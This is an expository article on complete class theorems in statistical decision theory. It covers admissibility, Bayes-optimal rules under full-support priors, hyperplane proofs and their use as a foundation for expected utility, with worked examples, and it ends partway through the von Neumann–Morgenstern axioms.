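# Complete class theorems: undominated decisions, coherent probabilities and unexploitable agents and markets

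## Decision rules, dominance and priors

A complete class theorem is a result in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. It concerns plans of action that meet a weak requirement, which is that no other available plan does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Under stated conditions, every such plan maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to those states. The statistician Abraham Wald proved general theorems of this kind in the 1940s, for use in statistics. Others have since read them as a foundation for rational choice in general, and closely related mathematics appears in the theory of betting, forecasting, asset prices and group decisions. In each of these fields, the question arises whether avoiding dominated choices commits an agent or a market to probabilities. Where the mathematics does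 yield probabilities, they may still not represent anyone's beliefs.

### States, actions and payoff profiles

A decision problem starts from a list of *states*, each a complete way the world might be in the respects that matter to the decision. Exactly one state is the true one, and the agent does not know which. The agent picks an *action*, and the result depends on both the action and the state. A number called *utility* measures how good the result is for the agent. Before acting, the agent may receive an *observation*, a piece of evidence that is more likely in some states than in others.

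Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) uses the example of a factory lot that an inspector must accept or reject after testing a few units. For simplicity, suppose there are two states, a good lot with 10% defective units and a bad lot with 50%, and the inspector tests one unit. Accepting a good lot is worth 10, accepting a bad one is worth −10, and rejecting either is worth 0.

A *decision rule* is a plan that specifies which action to take after each possible observation. With two observations and two actions, the inspector has four of them:

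| Rule | Good lot | Bad lot |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 10 | −10 |
| Always reject | 0 | 0 |
| Accept if the unit is sound | 9 | −5 |
| Accept if the unit is defective | 1 | −5 |

The chance of drawing a sound unit is 0.9 in a good lot and 0.5 in a bad one, so the entries in the third row are 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.5 × (−10) = −5. Each row is a *payoff profile*, a list of one rule's expected utilities in each state. An expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. To fill in this table, the inspector needs to know how often a bad lot yields a defective unit, but not how often lots are bad.

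A *randomised rule* may leave the choice of action to a chance device with known odds, such as a coin. Write P(x | s) for the chance of observation x in state s, d(a | x) for the chance with which rule d selects action a after x, and u(s, a) for the utility of a in s. The entry for state s in the payoff profile of d is then

U(s, d) = Σₓ P(x | s) Σₐ d(a | x) u(s, a).

If an agent tosses a coin at the outset to decide which of two rules to follow, the resulting profile is the average of the two rules' profiles.

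Statisticians work with losses instead of payoffs. They call a rule's expected loss in each state its *risk function*, so a payoff profile is the negative of a risk function. Wald also set the loss of a correct decision at zero, which amounts to subtracting the best payoff in each state from all the payoffs in that state. This shifts every rule by the same amount in a given state, so it does not change how the rules compare in that state or which rule has the highest average for given weights on the states. It can change a choice based on worst cases, because the amount may differ from state to state. Wald's risk also includes the expected cost of testing, because his decision functions cover which tests to run and when to stop.

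### Dominance

One rule *dominates* another when its expected utility is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. Accepting on a sound unit dominates accepting on a defective one, because both have expected utility −5 in a bad lot, while in a good lot the first has 9 and the second has 1. A rule is *admissible* when no available rule dominates it. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, remarks that a statistician with both rules available would never want the dominated one, assuming they take about the same resources to compute. *On Experiments* (2025) notes that admissible procedures may be hard to implement, so this assumption matters in practice.

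Wald gives a less artificial example. An experimenter draws nine values from a normal distribution with variance 1 and must use either their average or their median to decide whether the distribution's unknown mean is below zero. Errors carry no loss when the true mean is very close to zero, so the two methods tie there, and the average does better everywhere else. If the true mean is 0.5, then by Wald's formulas the average gives the wrong answer about 6.7% of the time and the median about 11%. The experimenter therefore has no reason to use the median in this problem, whatever the true mean is.

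Dominance is only a partial order, as Duanmu and Roy (2016) point out in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. Many pairs of rules are incomparable because each is better than the other in some state. The following payoffs come from *Complete Class*, abramdemski's (2018) essay on the forum LessWrong. There are two states, three actions and no observations, so each action is itself a rule.

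| Action | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 1 |

No single action dominates another. B is better than A in state 1 and better than C in state 2, and it might appeal to a cautious person. But an agent who tosses a fair coin between A and C has expected payoffs of (5.5, 5.5), which beat B in both states. More generally, if the agent takes A with probability q and C otherwise, the expected payoffs are (10 − 9q, 1 + 9q), which beat B's (2, 2) in both states for every q between 1/9 and 8/9. So B is admissible when the agent can choose only among the three actions, but inadmissible once randomised rules are allowed.

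The comparison uses expected utilities before the toss. An agent who tosses the coin, draws A and is in state 1 gets 1, when B would have given her 2. Dominance by a randomised rule is therefore a reason to reject a rule only for someone who already values a gamble by its average utility over known odds.

B loses to the fair coin by 3.5 in each state. A rule is *uniformly dominated*, as B is here, when another rule does better in every state by at least some fixed positive amount. Ordinary dominance is a weaker condition. Suppose the agent also had an action D with payoffs (10, 0). C dominates D, but no action or mixture pays more than 10 in state 1, so nothing uniformly dominates D. Terminology varies. Duanmu and Roy use the term "ε-domination", where ε is the size of the margin, and call a rule "extended admissible" if it is not ε-dominated for any positive ε. Wald uses "uniformly better"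 to mean ordinary dominance.

A *complete class* is a set of rules such that every rule outside it is dominated by one inside it. The set of all rules therefore qualifies. An agent can confine her search to a complete class and miss nothing, and the smaller the class, the more it narrows her search. Wald showed that the smallest complete class, if one exists, consists of exactly the admissible rules, but one may not exist. Duanmu and Roy describe a problem with a single state in which the agent names a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1, and loses that amount. Naming half as much is always better, so no rule is admissible, and discarding every dominated rule would leave none to choose from.

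### Priors and Bayes' theorem

A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states, held before any observation. A *full-support prior* gives every state a probability above zero. A rule is *Bayes-optimal* for a prior if no available rule has a higher expected utility, which is the average payoff across states, weighted by the prior. Statisticians call such a rule a "Bayes rule", which is easily confused with Bayes' rule, another name for Bayes' theorem, so *Complete Class* uses "bayes-optimal" instead.

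Bayes' theorem is the formula for revising a prior after an observation. It multiplies the prior probability of each state by the chance of the observation in that state, then divides each product by the sum of the products so the results add up to one. Suppose the inspector gives the lot an 80% chance of being good and the tested unit is defective. The products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for a good lot and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for a bad one, so the probability of a bad lot rises from 20% to 0.10/0.18, or about 56%.

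When the probability of a bad lot is 56%, accepting has an expected utility of about −1.1, so the inspector should reject. After a sound unit, that probability falls to 0.10/0.82, or about 12%, and accepting has an expected utility of about 7.6, so she should accept. She can reach the same plan without updating her probabilities by weighting the payoff profiles in the first table by the prior probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. "Accept if the unit is sound" then scores 7.2 − 1 = 6.2, compared with 6 for always accepting, 0 for always rejecting and −0.2 for the perverse rule.

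Rougier proves that the two routes agree whenever the number of actions is finite, which saves a lot of work in practice. An inspector might test ten units, record which are defective, and then choose between two actions. There are 1,024 possible records, so there are 2^1,024 non-random rules, a number with 309 digits. With a prior, she only has to choose the better action for the record she gets.

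In the three-action example, let p be the prior probability of state 1. The expected utilities are then 10 − 9p for A, 2 for B and 1 + 9p for C. A is best when p is below 1/2 and C when p is above it. At p = 1/2 they tie at 5.5, as does every mixture of the two. A coin toss between A and C dominates B, and B is not best for any p. By the complete class theorem for finitely many states, any action in such a problem that is optimal under no prior is dominated by another action or a mixture of actions.

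The calculation does not require p to be anyone's opinion. Non-negative numbers, one per state and summing to one, are *supporting weights* for a rule if no other rule has a higher weighted payoff under them. Rule A is supported by any weight on state 1 up to 1/2, with the remainder on state 2. The fair coin is supported only by equal weights. Supporting weights that a mathematician works out afterwards have the same mathematical form as a prior that someone holds.

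### Ranking rules or only discarding them

An agent with a prior can rank all her rules from best to worst. An agent without one can still "remove rules that are obviously not optimal", in the words of *On Experiments*. Rougier presents this as the accepted procedure among frequentist statisticians, who dislike prior distributions and need some other way to choose. It is hard to object to, but it may leave many rules to choose from. In the example it eliminates B and leaves A, C and all the mixtures between them, with no guidance on which to pick. C's payoff is ten times A's in state 1 and a tenth of A's in state 2.

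An agent who discards a rule because it is inadmissible knows that a better one exists, but not necessarily which one. A is admissible, but it does not dominate the inadmissible B, and an agent who moved from B to A would be worse off in state 1. Rougier notes that statisticians sometimes keep using rules that they know or suspect to be inadmissible, arguing that nobody has identified the rule that dominates them, and he advises against using this argument with a client.

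To choose among the survivors without a prior, the agent needs another criterion. Wald used *minimax*, which minimises the greatest risk. When risk is utility with its sign reversed, this means making the worst entry in the payoff profile as high as possible. Among the non-randomised actions, minimax picks B, whose worst entry is 2, compared with 1 for A and C. If randomised rules are allowed, it picks the fair coin, whose worst entry is 5.5. The fair coin is also Bayes-optimal for the prior (1/2, 1/2), the prior under which the agent's maximum expected utility is lowest. Wald called such a prior "least favorable" and showed that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax rule is Bayes-optimal for a prior of this kind.

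The minimax choice can depend on what counts as zero loss in each state. In the lot example, always rejecting has the best worst-case utility, 0. But if a correct decision counts as zero loss, as it did for Wald, always rejecting has a maximum risk of 10, the utility forgone on a good lot, while accepting on a sound unit has a maximum risk of 5. The convention makes no difference in the three-action example, because the best payoff is 10 in both states.

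### Wald's route back to priors

Wald (1902–1950) trained as a mathematician in Vienna and left for the United States in 1938, after the Nazi takeover of Austria. Statisticians at the time treated hypothesis testing and estimation as separate problems. According to Schneeweiss's *Abraham Wald* (2005), Wald's 1939 paper brought both into one framework and already contained loss, risk, admissibility, minimax and Bayes solutions, though not always under those names. In 1945 Wald connected this framework to John von Neumann's game theory by treating the statistician as a player against "Nature", which picks the state. He conceded that Nature can hardly be supposed to want the statistician to lose, but he still found the mathematics of two-person games useful.

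The notion of a complete class came from the statistician Erich Lehmann, who found the smallest such class for one special family of tests. Wald's general results soon followed. Wald (1947), *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed under weak conditions that for every procedure that is not Bayes-optimal, some Bayes-optimal procedure has no greater risk in any state. The class is called "essentially" complete because the rule inside it need only be as good, not better. The conditions of his general theory still excluded some ordinary problems, such as those about a normal distribution whose mean could be any number, and Wald (1949), *Statistical Decision Functions*, relaxed them. His book of the same title came out in 1950, the year he died. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, treated the finite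 case.

Wald wrote in the book that in many statistical problems the existence of a prior "cannot be postulated", and that where one does exist the experimenter usually does not know it. Schneeweiss describes minimax rules as the ultimate goal of the theory. Wald included Bayes solutions mainly because they kept appearing in his basic results, not because he set out to defend priors. Under his conditions, Bayes solutions form a complete class, so a statistician who refuses to name a prior can still restrict herself to rules that are optimal for some prior.

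Later writers have made stronger claims for the theorem than Wald did. *On Experiments* concludes from it that Bayesian methods supply every rule a sensible decision maker should use, and *Complete Class* presents the theorem as the best justification for Bayesian decision theory. Wald's claim was about which rules to consider, and it holds even if the experimenter has no opinion about the state.

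## The complete class theorem for finitely many states

In a decision problem with finitely many states, observations and actions, where the agent may use randomised rules, a rule is admissible exactly when it is Bayes-optimal for some full-support prior. A few lines of algebra show that any rule that is Bayes-optimal for a full-support prior is admissible. Conversely, a geometrical argument shows that any admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior, and a further step shows that this prior can be chosen to have full support. Only the last step requires finitely many observations and actions.

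### From a full-support prior to an admissible rule

Suppose that rule d is Bayes-optimal for a full-support prior p, and that another rule d′ dominates it. In every state the difference U(s, d′) − U(s, d) is then zero or positive, and in at least one state it is positive. Since p gives that state a probability above zero,

Σₛ p(s) [U(s, d′) − U(s, d)] > 0.

The left-hand side is the expected utility of d′ minus that of d. So d′ has a higher expected utility than d under p, which contradicts the assumption that d is Bayes-optimal. Hence no rule dominates d.

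The proof requires a prior with full support. If d′ did better than d only in a state with probability zero, the sum would be zero and there would be no contradiction. A prior that gives some states probability zero still guarantees admissibility when it has only one best rule, because a rule that dominated the best one would score at least as well under any prior, so it would tie for best. Cheng and Börgers (2023) cover this case in *Dominance and Optimality* and call such choices "uniquely optimal".

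### From an admissible rule to a prior

To prove the converse, we have to find a prior, because none is given. We can treat each payoff profile as a point with one coordinate for each state, so with two states the profiles lie in a plane.

Let S be the set of all achievable profiles. If two profiles are in S, the agent can toss a coin with any odds to choose between the rules that achieve them, so every point on the line segment joining the two profiles is also in S. A set with this property is *convex*.

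Now let r be the profile of an admissible rule, and let Q be the set of all points, achievable or not, that are at least as high as r in every coordinate and higher in at least one. With two states, Q is the quarter of the plane above and to the right of r, without r itself. Q is convex, since any weighted average of two points that improve on r also improves on r. Because the rule is admissible, no achievable profile improves on r, so S and Q have no point in common.

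The *separating hyperplane theorem* applies to any two convex sets in a finite-dimensional space that have no point in common. It guarantees that some hyperplane has one set on each side, although both sets may touch it. A hyperplane is a line in the plane, a flat surface in three-dimensional space, and the equivalent in higher dimensions. It consists of the points z that satisfy w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ = c for some number c and some numbers w₁, …, wₙ that are not all zero. These numbers form the *normal vector*, which is perpendicular to the hyperplane. Writing w·z for the weighted sum, the theorem gives

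w·z ≤ c for every z in S, and w·z ≥ c for every z in Q.

Since r is in S, w·r is at most c. Q contains points arbitrarily close to r, so w·r is also at least c. Therefore w·r = c, and no achievable profile has a higher weighted sum than r.

None of the weights can be negative. If we raise r by t > 0 in state s and leave the other coordinates unchanged, the new point belongs to Q, so w·r + t·wₛ ≥ c. Since w·r = c and t > 0, wₛ ≥ 0.

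The weights are non-negative and not all zero, so their sum is positive. Dividing each weight by the sum gives numbers that add up to one, and these form a prior for which the rule is Bayes-optimal. This prior consists of the rule's supporting weights and need not represent anyone's beliefs.

*Complete Class* gives essentially this proof. Rougier draws it for two states, starting from the prior, which fixes the slope of a line. He slides the line towards the achievable set until it touches. The point of contact is the profile of a Bayes-optimal rule.

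The argument requires convexity, and therefore randomised rules. Among the actions A = (1, 10), B = (2, 2) and C = (10, 1) from the previous section, B is admissible if the agent cannot randomise, but it is not optimal under any prior.

The number of states must be finite because this form of the separation theorem holds only in finitely many dimensions. The proof does not depend on the number of actions.

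### The three actions, with and without a signal

If the agent can randomize among A, B and C, the achievable set is a triangle with the three payoff profiles at its corners. Its undominated edge runs from A to C along the line x + y = 11, where x is the payoff in state 1 and y the payoff in state 2. The line's normal vector is (1, 1), which rescales to the prior (1/2, 1/2). B's payoffs add up to only 4, so B lies below the line.

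A mixture strictly between A and C, such as the fair coin, has only one supporting line, the one along the edge, so it is optimal for only one set of prior weights. At a corner such as A, the supporting line can pivot without cutting into the triangle, so A is optimal for a range of priors.

Suppose now that the agent sees either signal 1 or signal 2 before acting, and that in each state the signal matches the state with probability 0.8. The agent has three possible actions after each signal, so there are nine non-random rules.

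| After signal 1 | After signal 2 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 10 |
| C | A | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| C | C | 10 | 1 |
| B | A | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| C | B | 8.4 | 1.8 |
| A | B | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| B | C | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| A | C | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| B | B | 2 | 2 |

The agent follows the signal by taking C after signal 1 and A after signal 2. In either state she then gets 10 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, an average of 8.2. The fair coin between A and C was admissible without the signal, but its profile of (5.5, 5.5) is now worse in both states than following the signal.

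The undominated frontier now has two edges, which meet at (8.2, 8.2). On the edge from "always A" to that point, the agent gains 7.2 in state 1 and gives up 1.8 in state 2, so the normal vector is proportional to (1.8, 7.2) and the prior is (0.2, 0.8). On the edge from that point to "always C", the numbers are reversed and the prior is (0.8, 0.2). Following the signal is optimal whenever the probability p of state 1 is between 0.2 and 0.8.

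Bayes' theorem gives the same limits. The agent should prefer C to A when the probability of state 1 is at least 1/2. After signal 1 that probability is 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)), which is at least 1/2 when p is at least 0.2. After signal 2 it is 0.2p / (0.2p + 0.8(1 − p)), which is at most 1/2 when p is at most 0.8. If p is 0.1, signal 1 raises the probability of state 1 to only about 0.31, so the agent should take A whichever signal she sees.

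Rougier's proof that the two methods agree shows why this works. The expected utility of a rule is a sum with one term for each observation, and the agent's planned action for an observation affects only that observation's term. She can therefore maximise each term separately. For signal 1, action a contributes 0.8p·u(1, a) + 0.2(1 − p)·u(2, a). Dividing this by the probability of signal 1 turns the weights into the updated probabilities without changing which action is best.

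Some uses of B are harder to rule out. An agent might take the safe action B after signal 1 and A after signal 2, for a profile of (1.8, 8.4). None of the other eight rules dominates this one. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose between always taking A and following the signal, she gets (4.6, 9.1), which is better in both states.

### Why "some prior" is not the right condition

*Complete Class* states its main theorem for finite problems in a simpler form, in which a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The hyperplane argument proves the "only if" part, but the "if" part is false because the prior may assign zero probability to some states.

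Suppose there is no signal. C dominates the action D = (10, 0) from the previous section, but an agent certain of state 1 assigns both an expected utility of 10, and no action has a higher one. So D is Bayes-optimal for the prior (1, 0) although it is inadmissible.

Such ties arise when some observations are impossible under the prior. Suppose a warning light comes on half the time in state 2 and never in state 1. An agent who is certain of state 1 plans to take C while the light is off, and her expected utility does not depend on what she plans to do if it comes on. Her profile is (10, 1) if she takes C regardless, and (10, 5.5) if she switches to A when the light is on. Both plans are Bayes-optimal for her prior, but the second dominates the first.

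The theorem is correct for finite problems if it requires a prior with full support. Cheng and Börgers prove this version and remark that the statistical literature does not seem to have noticed that the prior can have full support. Rougier's 2017 lecture notes had already required such a prior, but they assume only that the number of states is finite, which is not enough for the theorem to hold.

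### Why finite problems allow full support

The hyperplane argument shows only that the weights are not negative. Getting weights that are all positive requires a stronger kind of separation, which is available when the agent has finitely many non-random rules.

Let v₁, …, vₘ be their profiles. The profile of every randomised rule is a weighted average of these, because an agent who randomises separately after each observation could get the same profile by choosing a complete plan at random at the start. The achievable set is therefore a polygon, or its equivalent in higher dimensions.

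Let r be an admissible profile, and let K be the set of all sums λ₁(v₁ − r) + … + λₘ(vₘ − r) with every λᵢ non-negative. K contains every move away from r that the agent can make by mixing in other rules, scaled by any non-negative factor. If K contained a point with no negative coordinate and at least one positive coordinate, a small step from r in that direction would give an achievable profile that dominates r. So K does not intersect the set T of points whose coordinates are non-negative and add up to one.

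Because finitely many vectors generate K, it is *closed*, meaning that it contains every point that its members approach. T is closed, bounded and convex. There is therefore a gap between the two sets, and some hyperplane lies in it. This gives a vector w and a number c with w·k < c for every k in K and w·z > c for every z in T. The zero vector is in K, so c is positive. For each state s, the point with 1 in state s and 0 elsewhere is in T, so wₛ > c > 0 and every weight is positive.

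We now show that no rule scores higher than r under these weights. If w·k were positive for some k in K, multiplying k by a large enough number would give a member of K with a weighted sum above c, which is impossible. So w·(vᵢ − r) ≤ 0 for every i. Dividing w by the sum of its entries gives the full-support prior.

Any move away from an admissible rule that helps in some states must hurt in others. With finitely many corners, the agent can gain only a limited amount in one state for each unit she gives up elsewhere. A large enough finite ratio of weights can offset this gain, so no state needs a weight of zero.

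### Curved frontiers

With infinitely many actions there may be no such limit. The commenter jessicata raised this type of example in the discussion of *Complete Class*. There are two states, and the agent's action is to announce a probability q for state 1. She loses the square of her error, so her payoff is −(1 − q)² in state 1 and −q² in state 2.

Always forecasting 0 gives the profile (−1, 0). This is admissible, because any other forecast, and any mixture that includes one, loses something in state 2. For an agent who gives state 1 probability p, however, the expected payoff of forecast q is

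−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p),

which is highest at q = p. *On Experiments* uses the standard term "proper" for a loss function under which an agent does best by reporting her own probabilities. The forecast 0 is therefore optimal only for the prior (0, 1), which gives state 1 no weight at all.

The frontier is a curve that is horizontal at (−1, 0). Moving the forecast from 0 to 0.01 raises the payoff by 0.0199 in state 1 and lowers it by 0.0001 in state 2, a ratio of 199 to 1. Moving it to 0.0001 instead gives a ratio of 19,999 to 1. The ratio grows without limit as the move shrinks, so no full-support prior puts enough weight on state 2 to make 0 the best forecast. If the agent could announce only multiples of 0.01, the best announcement would be the multiple closest to p, so 0 would be optimal for every p up to 0.005. Finer grids shrink this range, and in the continuous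 problem 0 is optimal only when p = 0.

In reply to the example, the essay's author, abramdemski, acknowledged that he had assumed a strict inequality where the hyperplane theorem gives only a weak one. He suspected that full support might still be the right condition when there are finitely many actions, and this is correct if there are also finitely many observations.

The same problem can arise with only two actions if the range of observations is infinite. Suppose the agent must guess the state from a measurement that is normally distributed around 0 in state 1 and around 1 in state 2, with variance 1 in both. Always guessing state 1 is admissible, because any rule that sometimes guesses state 2 is sometimes wrong in state 1. But an agent who gives state 2 any positive probability will guess state 2 after a large enough measurement, so always guessing state 1 is not optimal under any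 full-support prior.

A weaker result holds for curved frontiers. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies the same geometry with members of a group in place of states. It cites a 1953 theorem by Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell that every admissible point of a closed convex set is a limit of points that maximise a weighted sum with all weights positive. For example, the forecast 0 is the limit of the forecasts 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, each of which is optimal for the full-support prior that matches it.

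With three or more states, the limit of such rules may itself be inadmissible. A simplified version of an example that Che and colleagues take from the 1953 paper has actions with payoffs (x, √(1 − x²), 0) for every x from 0 to 0.6, and another action V with payoffs (0, 1, 1). Each action with x above 0 is optimal for some full-support prior. At x = 0.28, for instance, prior weights in the proportion 28 : 96 : 2 make it optimal. But as x falls to 0, the payoffs approach (0, 1, 0), which V dominates. So neither the rules optimal for full-support priors nor the limits of those rules match the admissible rules exactly in every problem.

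Che and colleagues find an exact condition that uses several sets of weights in succession. The agent keeps the rules that are best under the first set, then those among them that are best under the second, and so on. The final set must give every state a positive weight, and she never needs more sets than there are states. If the achievable set is closed and convex, a rule is admissible exactly when it survives some procedure of this kind. For the prior (1, 0), C and D tie in the first round. Equal weights in a second round give C 5.5 and D 5, so D is eliminated. The forecast 0 survives because it is the only best choice when all the weight is on state 2. Statisticians call a related idea "stepwise Bayes". *A Minimal Complete Class Theorem for Decision Problems* (Li and Meeden, 1994) uses it in a theorem for finitely many states.

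Che and colleagues also note that if the achievable set is closed and has no flat parts on its boundary, the admissible points are exactly those that maximise some non-negative weighting. The same is true of the forecasting problem, because every prior has a single best forecast. A forecast is therefore admissible exactly when it is best under some prior, and requiring full support would wrongly exclude the forecasts 0 and 1. In finite problems the prior must have full support, because otherwise inadmissible rules like D would also qualify.

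### The smallest complete class

So far the theorem shows which rules are admissible. To justify ignoring the others, we must also show that each inadmissible rule is dominated by an admissible one. This isn't true in every decision problem, because Section 1's problem of naming a number above zero had no admissible rules.

In a finite problem, every inadmissible rule is dominated by an admissible one. The achievable payoff profiles that are at least as good as the inadmissible rule's in every state form a closed and bounded set, so one of them has the highest sum of payoffs. Any profile that dominated this one would also be in the set and have a higher sum, so this one is admissible. Its sum is also higher than the original rule's, because the set includes a profile that dominates the original. It is therefore better than the original in at least one state and no worse in any.

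The admissible rules therefore form a complete class. Every complete class must contain all of them, because a class that left one out would have to include a rule that dominates it, and no rule dominates an admissible rule. In a finite problem, the smallest complete class thus consists of exactly the rules that are Bayes-optimal for full-support priors. In 1947 Wald worked with the Bayes solutions for all priors, a class that is also complete in finite problems but can include unnecessary rules such as D.

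The result leaves the factory inspector from the previous section with three basic rules: always reject, accept if the unit is sound, or always accept. Accepting if the unit is sound is optimal when the probability of a good lot is between 5/14 and 5/6, or about 36% and 83%. She should always reject below that range and always accept above it. If she has no prior, she can still restrict herself to these three rules and mixtures of neighbouring ones. Mixing "always reject" with "always accept" is a mistake, since choosing between them with a fair coin yields an average of 5 in a good lot and −5 in a bad one, while accepting if the unit is sound yields 9 and −5.

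### Actions that are never a best response

Game theorists use a version of the theorem in which an opponent's choice replaces the state and a player's belief about that choice replaces the prior. An action is a *best response* to a belief if no other action has a higher expected payoff under that belief. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, showed that in a finite game an action is never a best response exactly when some mixture of other actions pays more against every choice the opponent could make. With several opponents, the belief has to assign probabilities to combinations of their choices.

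With finitely many states, doing better in every state is the same as uniform dominance, because the smallest of finitely many positive margins is positive. So a rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior exactly when no rule uniformly dominates it. D meets this condition, although C dominates it in the ordinary sense. Cheng and Börgers match the first equivalence, between Bayes-optimality for some prior and the absence of uniform dominance, to one of Pearce's lemmas. They match the second, between admissibility and Bayes-optimality for a full-support prior, to the next lemma.

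*Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) calls the result on best responses the Wald–Pearce lemma and describes its key idea as a change in the order of two quantifiers. If B is never a best response, then for every belief some action beats B, but that action may depend on the belief. A does better than B when state 2 is likely, and C does better when state 1 is likely. The lemma guarantees that a single mixture of actions beats B for every belief.

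Battigalli (2026) proves the lemma in lecture slides by applying the minimax theorem, von Neumann's result on two-person games, to the player's gain from abandoning an action. For B, an agent who gives state 1 probability p can gain 8 − 9p by switching to A or 9p − 1 by switching to C. The larger of these two gains is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 3.5. If the agent must instead choose a mixture before knowing p, taking A with probability q and C otherwise, she gains 8 − 9q over B in state 1 and 9q − 1 in state 2. Her guaranteed gain is greatest at q = 1/2, where it is also 3.5. The minimax theorem ensures that the two figures agree. Since they are positive, B is not optimal for any belief and is uniformly dominated.

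Cheng and Börgers reach the same conclusion with a different hyperplane. They plot how much each alternative action gains over B as the belief p varies, with one coordinate per alternative. The points (8 − 9p, 9p − 1) form a line segment that misses the region where neither gain is positive, because at every belief some alternative beats B. A line separates the segment from that region, and its normal vector, scaled to sum to one, can be taken as (1/2, 1/2). Its components are the probabilities with which the coin that beats B picks each alternative. In the diagram of payoff profiles, the normal vector instead gave the prior that supports the coin.

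*Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends the lemma from finite games to games with compact strategy sets. A set of numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded. The forecasting problem has a compact set of actions, and the forecast 0 fits the lemma because it is a best response to certainty of state 2 and no mixture beats it in both states.

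## What the theorem assumes when it is used to justify expected utility

Wald used complete classes to narrow a statistician's search for a good procedure. Abram Demski's *Complete Class* uses the theorem to answer the more general question of why an agent who cares only about results should choose as if she had probabilities and maximised expected utility. The proof is sound for finite problems, but using it as a justification also requires assumptions about chances, utilities, coins and states, some of which are close to what the argument is meant to establish.

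### Demski's argument

Two familiar arguments for expected utility involve an opponent who takes the agent's money. In a Dutch book, a bookmaker offers the agent bets that she finds acceptable individually but that together lose her money whatever happens. In a money pump, the agent prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry, so she pays a little for each swap and ends up with the flavour she started with. Demski had earlier derived decision theory from these two arguments alone, extending work by Stuart Armstrong, and found the result unsatisfying. Both arguments use games that an agent may never play to criticise her real decisions. The first also equates belief with willingness to bet, and the second assumes that she will not notice she is going in circles. He still finds the arguments useful in practice, because an agent who keeps switching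 between flavours never gets to eat any of them.

A criticism based on the theorem applies to the decision the agent is actually making. Suppose she is about to take action B from the earlier example, which pays 2 in both states. She could instead toss a fair coin between A, which pays (1, 10), and C, which pays (10, 1), and expect 5.5 in either state. This criticism requires no bookmaker, series of trades or stated beliefs. Demski also likes that the critic helps the agent instead of exploiting her. If she cares about results, an offer of better ones gives her a direct reason to change her plan.

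The argument has five premises:

1. An agent should not follow a dominated rule.
2. The chance of each observation in each state is known, or the observation is itself part of the state.
3. In each state, a number measures how good each result is for the agent.
4. The agent can randomise at known odds, and in each state she values a randomised rule at its average utility.
5. The state does not depend on what the agent chooses.

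If there are finitely many states, observations and actions, the agent should therefore use a rule that is Bayes-optimal for some full-support prior. The premise about utility also implies that she can compare any two results in a state, which agents with incomplete preferences cannot do.

The premise about dominance has the widest support. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes respect for dominance as almost universally accepted, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists. According to both, the difficulty lies in choosing among the undominated actions. The other premises are more open to dispute, and they affect which rules count as dominated.

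### The chances of observations

The theorem usually starts from the chance of each observation in each state. This is awkward if the aim is to persuade someone who does not yet accept probabilities. Demski avoids this by making the observation part of the state. For example, a thermometer might read one degree when the true temperature is zero. Demski uses two states, one with the error and one without, instead of a single state in which the error has some chance of happening. Every observation then has a chance of 0 or 1 in each state, and the proof works as before.

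The solution is valid, but it makes the theorem less restrictive. Consider again the agent who sees a signal before choosing among A, B and C. There are now four states:

| Plan | State 1, signal 1 | State 1, signal 2 | State 2, signal 1 | State 2, signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C after signal 1, A after signal 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| A after signal 1, C after signal 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Fair coin between A and C | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
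| Always B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the signal was known to match the state 80% of the time, following it scored 8.2 in both states, and doing the opposite scored only 2.8. With four states, neither plan dominates the other. If all four states have equal weight, every plan that avoids B scores 5.5, so all these plans are admissible. The theorem still rules out any plan that uses B. An agent who trusts the signal can give more weight to the states where it is right, but she can avoid dominated plans without doing so.

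*Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (Manski, 2008) gives an example in which enlarging the states has the same effect. A farmer has three fields. She can plant corn or soy in the first, soy or nothing in the second, and corn or nothing in the third. A field of corn earns 2 in state 1 and loses 1 in state 2, soy does the reverse, and an empty field earns 0. Two of her eight plans are dominated. For example, planting corn in the first field and nothing elsewhere yields (2, −1), which is worse in both states than the (3, 0) from planting corn, soy and corn. Suppose instead that she will be allowed to plant only one field and must commit to a plan before she knows which. If the state also specifies the field, no plan dominates another, because a gain on one field can no longer make up for a loss on another.

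### Utility within each state

To show that B is a mistake, the argument needs the sizes of the gaps between results in each state, not just their ranking. Suppose B gave 9 in both states instead of 2. The ranking would stay the same, with C best and A worst in state 1 and the reverse in state 2, but the coin's 5.5 would no longer beat B. B would then be optimal for any prior that gives state 1 a probability between 1/9 and 8/9.

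To obtain numbers with meaningful gaps, Demski suggests applying a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various results with known odds. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms, she ranks them by the average of some utility function:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
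- Transitivity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she finds some lottery between X and Z exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a lottery that offers some chance of X to one that offers the same chance of Y and is otherwise identical.

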